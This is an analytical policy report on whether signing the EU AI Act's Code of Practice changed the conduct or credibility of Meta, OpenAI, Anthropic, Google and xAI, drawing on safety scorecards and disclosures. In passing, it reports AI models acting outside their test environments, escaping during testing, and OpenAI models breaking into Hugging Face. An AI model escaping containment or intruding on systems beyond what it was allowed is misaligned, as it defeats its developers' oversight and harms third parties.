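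In early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but for which it had still found none. Fourteen are from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. None are from Meta or xAI, and every company on the list is a full signatory.

AI Accountability Lab's December list is good evidence that signatories left gaps, but poor evidence that they left more than other companies. The lab calls the list preliminary, and the results partly reflect how the lab compiled it. The list includes no Chinese models, although the lab complained in August that Alibaba and Baidu, neither of which has signed, had published no summaries. Large signatories also release many more models than Meta does. The lab may also have missed some summaries, since it found Google's and Anthropic's pages more or less by accident.

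The signatories' summaries weren't much better either. According to Maynard, Meta and xAI answered all six of the template's questions about where their data came from, while Google answered three. AI Accountability Lab graded the five companies' summaries similarly, between C+ and D+.

### OpenAI's account of how it follows the Code

OpenAI described its own adherence in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began. The document says OpenAI tests its models extensively before release, publishes system cards with major releases, and has outside experts in its Red Teaming Network try to make models misbehave. It also cites the company's work with two government bodies that test AI models, the American CAISI and the British AISI, and its public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

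OpenAI says it had been doing most of this "for years", and it presents the Code as a good match for its existing practices, as it did when it signed. That may well be true, but it makes the account weak evidence that signing changed anything.

OpenAI published a new document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, including the Code, according to its announcement. The document serves as both the one that SB-53 requires in California and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires in Europe. Its definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

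OpenAI is fairly open about where it falls short of the Code's plan. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for that risk, which is one of the four that the Code makes compulsory. It argues that influence campaigns are easier to catch by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That view is reasonable, but the Code calls for both, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for more.

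The July account omits some awkward subjects. It describes the Code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security" but doesn't mention copyright, which one of the three chapters OpenAI signed covers. Its cybersecurity section describes help for European defenders but doesn't mention that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. These omissions are unsurprising in a public relations post, but a reader could not have learned from it how well OpenAI was following the Code.

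### Outside evaluation is the hardest test to apply

The Code most clearly goes beyond the Act on external testing, so a difference between Meta and the signatories would be especially informative. Most of the evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI names government testers. Google said when it released Gemini 3 Pro that the British institute and several private firms had assessed it. Anthropic's framework commits the company to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI cited independent cyber tests in December 2025 but didn't say who had carried them out. It is unclear what outside testing Meta arranged.

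When a company says outsiders tested a model, readers learn little about how much time or access the testers had, or whether they could publish unfavourable results. The Code sets conditions on all three. Only the testers, the companies and perhaps the AI Office know whether the signatories met those conditions. In August 2026, the AI Office asked some developers about outside evaluators, but the developers' answers are not public.

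### Incidents in testing happened on both sides

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all full signatories, disclosed that models had acted outside their test environments. Meta, which had refused to sign, made the same kind of disclosure, so these incidents don't show that signatories behaved differently.

Incident disclosures are also hard to compare. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and if it reports them candidly, it will look worse than a company that keeps quiet. Judging companies by their number of disclosures could therefore penalise the behaviour the Code is supposed to encourage. Signing may have made companies report incidents to the AI Office sooner or in more detail, but the public record can't show that.

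The incidents show that a company could sign the safety chapter and still have a serious failure. OpenAI states that its risk assessment covers models it has deployed externally, and internal use only "in some cases". A model can escape during a test long before its developer is ready to release it, so a developer whose framework is built mainly around release will catch such risks late.

### Why five companies can't settle the question

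Meta is the only company in the group that rejected the whole Code. Between its refusal and the end of 2026, it moved from Llama to the new Muse models, and either its new strategy or its decision not to sign could explain its later behaviour. Comparing Meta with another large developer that rejected the whole Code would help to separate these explanations, but the obvious candidates are Chinese companies, which differ from Meta in many other ways.

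The companies also chose whether to sign, and those already working roughly as the Code describes had less to lose by signing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the safety chapter's measures with what AI companies were already doing. When Anthropic publishes a system card in 2026, it is continuing a practice that began before it signed. It would be fairest to compare each company's conduct before and after signing, and xAI is the only one of the four signatories whose conduct clearly changed in the Code's direction.

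Even for xAI, other laws make it hard to tell whether signing the Code affected behavior. The AI Act binds all five companies, and California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and a report with each new frontier model. xAI's December framework cites California's law, its June framework cites the Code, and OpenAI wrote one document for both. If Meta publishes a framework and a safety report because California requires them, its record will look like a signatory's even though it didn't sign the Code.

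The four tests also don't cover the unredacted frameworks and model reports that signatories send to the AI Office. If signing made OpenAI or Google more careful than Meta, the evidence is probably in those confidential files.

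## Did the refusal cost Meta credibility?

Refusing to sign the Code probably did little harm to Meta's credibility with the people who grade AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, whose safety index takes the Code into account, raised Meta's score slightly after the refusal. Over the same year, xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell to a failing grade. Meta already had a poor reputation on safety, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Code.

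The refusal cost Meta credibility, in a sense that evidence can test, if outsiders who judge AI companies' safety trusted Meta less because of it. A low grade after July 2025 isn't enough to show this, since Meta might have received the same grade if it had signed. The refusal also had to give them new information. Meta had turned down another voluntary EU pledge in 2024, and Joel Kaplan had called the Code unworkable in February 2025, so anyone who followed the company closely already expected it not to sign.

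### What the scorecards counted

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most useful scorecard here, because it lists the Code as an item and has editions from before and after the refusal. The institute describes the index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so a lower grade is close to a loss of credibility.

Two other scorecards are less useful here. SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Signing the Code is not one of the criteria, so a signature could raise a company's rating only by changing what its framework says. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates what developers disclose about their models, and its October 2023 and May 2024 editions came out too early to reflect the Code.

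The Future of Life Institute published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) on 17 July 2025, the day before Kaplan announced the refusal, so the index is a good starting point. Its scores use the American grade-point scale, on which 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F.

| Company (chapters signed) | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (none) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
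| xAI (Safety and Security) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Google DeepMind (all) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |

Meta, which refused to sign the code, gained 0.26 points over the year, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gained 0.25 although Google signed the full code. Meta went from fifth of seven companies to sixth of eight in December, when the Chinese developer Z.ai narrowly overtook it, and then to fourth of nine.

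These comparisons are rough because the institute added companies and indicators over time, and between December and July two of its eight reviewers left and one joined. A change of a few hundredths of a point is therefore meaningless. But a serious loss of trust in Meta should have lowered its score, which instead rose.

A small loss of credibility might also not have shown up in the index, because the Code is only one of ten indicators in its Information Sharing domain, and the overall score is the average of six domains. Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain. If they weighted all ten indicators equally, the Code would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, and moving from the worst to the best possible mark on it would add about 0.07 points. That would have raised Meta's December score to at most about 1.17, level with xAI, and left its July 2026 grade at D+.

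The domain grades are a better test of whether the refusal hurt Meta's credibility, since signing should matter most in Information Sharing. The table lists the December 2025 grades, then the July 2026 grades.

| Domain | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing (includes the Code) | D-, then D+ | C, then D | C, then B- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+, then C- | D+, then D | C+, then C |
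| Risk Assessment | D, then D+ | D, then D- | C+, then C+ |

Meta's D- for Information Sharing in December is the best sign in these figures that the refusal hurt its credibility. It was the lowest of the eight companies' grades in that category, below even those of three Chinese developers that had taken no public position on the Code. However, Meta had also ignored the institute's survey, published no system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot) and stayed out of a G7 reporting scheme, any of which could have lowered the grade.

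By July Meta had returned the survey and its grade had risen, although it still hadn't signed the Code. xAI, which had always returned the survey before, didn't return it this time, and its grade fell. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators, so it nominally counts as much as signing the Code.

### Did the signature help xAI?

xAI promised to follow the Code's safety chapter but lost ground on frameworks and risk assessment, where the promise should have helped most if evaluators valued it. In December the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with publishing a safety framework that had numerical thresholds. In July 2026 it listed no progress for xAI and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment and pointed to the sexualised images people had made with Grok, which the safety chapter hardly covers.

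The July grade is a slightly unfair test of xAI's signature. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, but xAI's clearest response to the chapter it had signed, a new framework that plainly follows the Code, took effect on 30 June. The next edition will be a better test, though the new framework lacks the measurable thresholds that the institute has repeatedly asked for.

Mistral is a stronger example of how little signing the code counts in this index. It signed all three chapters but came last in July 2026 with a score of 0.33, behind Meta and every Chinese company in the index. It had published no safety framework, and reviewers thought its leaders played down the most serious risks. Some companies without a framework got a little credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed these as "generic".

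The four companies that signed the whole Code scored an average of 1.82 in July 2026, against 0.89 for the four that signed nothing. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for the whole difference. They were already the top three the day before Meta refused, so the Code can't explain a lead they had before signing it.

The institute has also become wary of stated commitments, which it called "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" in July 2026. It wrote that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, reassuring public statements diverged from the companies' commercial and political actions. An evaluator who considers commitments unreliable has little reason to mark Meta down heavily for refusing to make one.

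### Who held the refusal against Meta?

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gently advised Meta to improve its information sharing by signing the Code, completing the survey, taking part in international voluntary standards and publishing more substantial model cards. It told Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to "consider" signing too. It did not tell xAI to sign the two remaining chapters, so it apparently cared more about companies signing the safety chapter than the copyright one.

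By July 2026 the institute no longer advised Meta to sign the code. It now wanted Meta to protect whistleblowers, make its safety thresholds measurable and set up audits of its framework, all of which Meta could do without signing anything. The institute had also stopped advising the Chinese companies to sign, so the change doesn't show that it had forgiven Meta in particular.

Coverage of the scorecards didn't single Meta out for refusing. The headline of Kulp's Fortune article, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), grouped Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as companies with some of the worst grades, though Meta had refused the Code, DeepSeek had taken no position and xAI had signed one chapter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with companies weakening their existing promises, and named Meta among them, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

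Meta can't easily argue that it signs only what it intends to keep and is therefore more trustworthy than companies that sign and then back out. Reviewers found that it too had retreated from a pledge to pause development if risks became too high.

The Commission's warning of more scrutiny is still the most explicit use of the refusal against Meta by a regulator. It was sterner than the Commission's reaction a year earlier, when Meta, X and Apple declined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for following parts of the AI Act early. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said then that private companies were "entitled to make their own decisions" (Bustamante, 2024, *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*). The difference probably has more to do with the law than with trust, because the Pact had no legal effect, while the Code determines how a company shows that it complies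 with binding duties.

It is unclear whether legislators, investors or business customers trust Meta less because of the refusal. Customers have the most practical reason to care, but those that build on a model can ask for its documentation whether or not the provider has signed. Investors might worry about fines, but those depend on whether Meta complies with the AI Act. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and advertisers have no obvious reason to check who signed a code for model developers.

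### Signs that Meta paid little for it

The refusal evidently didn't stop Meta from launching in Europe, since Muse Spark reached the EU market on the day of its release. But a launch is weak evidence of trust, because any provider that complies with the law can sell in the EU, whatever officials think of it.

Meta could also still work with the AI Office after the refusal. When it signed the separate EU code on marking AI-generated content in July 2026, the Commission counted it among the prominent signatories. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch, the company's head of European public policy, wrote that Meta would work with the AI Office as technical standards developed. The Commission wanted well-known names on the new list and had no reason to turn Meta away over its earlier refusal. Even so, officials may have trusted Meta no more than before.

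### Older reasons to distrust Meta

Meta's reputation for safety was at its worst before the Code existed. The first edition of the index, in 2024, gave xAI a D- and Meta an F, which United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* described as "rock bottom". Meta's grade then rose to a D+ over a period that included the refusal.

The July 2026 reviewers gave many reasons for their low opinion of Meta. One called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers also mentioned chatbots that acted as sexual companions, Meta's undisclosed safety thresholds and a board with no power over model releases.

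They were particularly critical of how Meta treats dissent. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive who wrote a critical book about the company. The institute's December edition records that Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams and said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the agreement voluntarily. Haigh used Meta's conduct against it, but that conduct had nothing to do with the Code.

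A European official who distrusted Meta in August 2025 could have been reacting to the Commission's two recent fines against the company as well as to Kaplan's post.

The refusal may still have had some influence. Reviewers described Meta's stance towards safety regulation as adversarial, and some may have had the Code in mind. But the evidence they received on Europe cited Meta's lobbying on the AI Act in 2022 and 2023. They also received evidence of campaigns against safety bills in California and New York, so Meta would have looked adversarial even if it had signed.

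Meta also gave reviewers reasons to think better of it by publishing a fuller safety framework, offering rewards for finding flaws linked to catastrophic risks and starting to discuss those risks more after a change of leadership in 2025. These improvements could have hidden a penalty for the refusal, because the index can't separate the two effects. None of the three scorecards includes a proper test, which would give two groups of reviewers files on Meta that differ only in whether they include the line on the Code, and then compare the grades.

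### Was it a matter of principle?

People may forgive a refusal more easily if they believe it was principled. Kaplan said Meta objected to the text because it went beyond the law. Meta's record on other voluntary commitments is one way to check whether the refusal was principled.

| Commitment | What it involves | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul AI safety commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework written by the company itself | Signed |
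| EU AI Pact, 2024 | Follow key parts of the AI Act before the deadlines | Declined |
| G7 reporting scheme, from February 2025 | Complete a questionnaire on safety, published in full | No submission |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with other member companies | Signed |
| The Code, July 2025 | Follow detailed measures and report to the AI Office | Declined |
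| EU content-marking code, July 2026 | Mark and label AI-generated content | Signed, with reservations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary accord with the US government | Joined |

On the reading that favours Meta, the company objected to the Code itself rather than to European AI rules in general. Meta signed the content-marking code, which belongs to the same AI Act and involves the same AI Office. A company that opposed European AI rules on principle should have refused that too. Reinisch warned that a "growing array of different labels" could overwhelm people and that providers would face more regulatory complexity, but promised to work with officials to keep the approach practical. Google had also expressed reservations when it signed the Code in 2025. Since Meta was willing to sign a text it considered imperfect, it presumably saw more serious problems in the Code.

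The less flattering reading is that Meta signs commitments that require little change from it. Reinisch stressed that the content-marking code matched work Meta had been doing since February 2024. The Seoul commitments let each company write its own framework. The Code would have required more of Meta, since it calls for outside testers, unredacted reports to a regulator and a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

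Timing may have mattered too, since Meta signed the content-marking code days before the labelling duties and the Commission's power to impose fines took effect, whereas in July 2025 fines had been a year away. De Biase (2026) noted in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that joining the code makes it easier for a company to defend itself against accusations. He concluded that Meta, after opposing European rules on ideological grounds, had evidently become convinced that the European scheme was intelligent. That seems too generous, because his point about legal defence explains the signature just as well, and papers from 2026 that probably came from Meta were still calling for the Act to be paused.

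Meta declined the AI Pact the year before the Code came out, so its reluctance can't have been only about the Code's wording. The work of complying doesn't easily explain the decision either. Bustamante says the Pact asked companies to show clearly which content was made with AI, and Meta had announced its own labelling policy months earlier. Meta also didn't complete the G7 questionnaire, although it took little work and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google completed it.

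Copyright could connect the two European refusals. Bustamante writes that the Pact also covered AI training data and its compliance with copyright law. The Code has a chapter on copyright, while the content-marking code covers what a model produces. Meta's copyright lawsuits gave it a motive to avoid promises about training data, though this explanation is a guess from three cases.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that Meta became more cooperative. It declined most outside requests in late 2024 and 2025, then in 2026 it returned the institute's survey, signed the content-marking code and joined the White House accord. The accord is the weakest evidence of the three, because an American company has obvious reasons to accept an invitation from its own government. But the Code has no deadline for signing, and Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026,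 so something about the Code still deters it.

It is hard to tell whether Meta objects to the code's scope or to the burden of complying, partly because the measures that most clearly go beyond the AI Act, such as outside testing by default, are also among the most burdensome. Meta could settle the question by naming the measures it rejects. It has not done so in more than a year, which makes its claim to be objecting on principle harder to believe but doesn't disprove it.

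The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so Meta may have to explain its refusal better by the summer of 2027. If a revised Code drops the measures that exceed the Act, Meta will need a different reason to keep refusing, and Kaplan's objection will look sincere if Meta signs.
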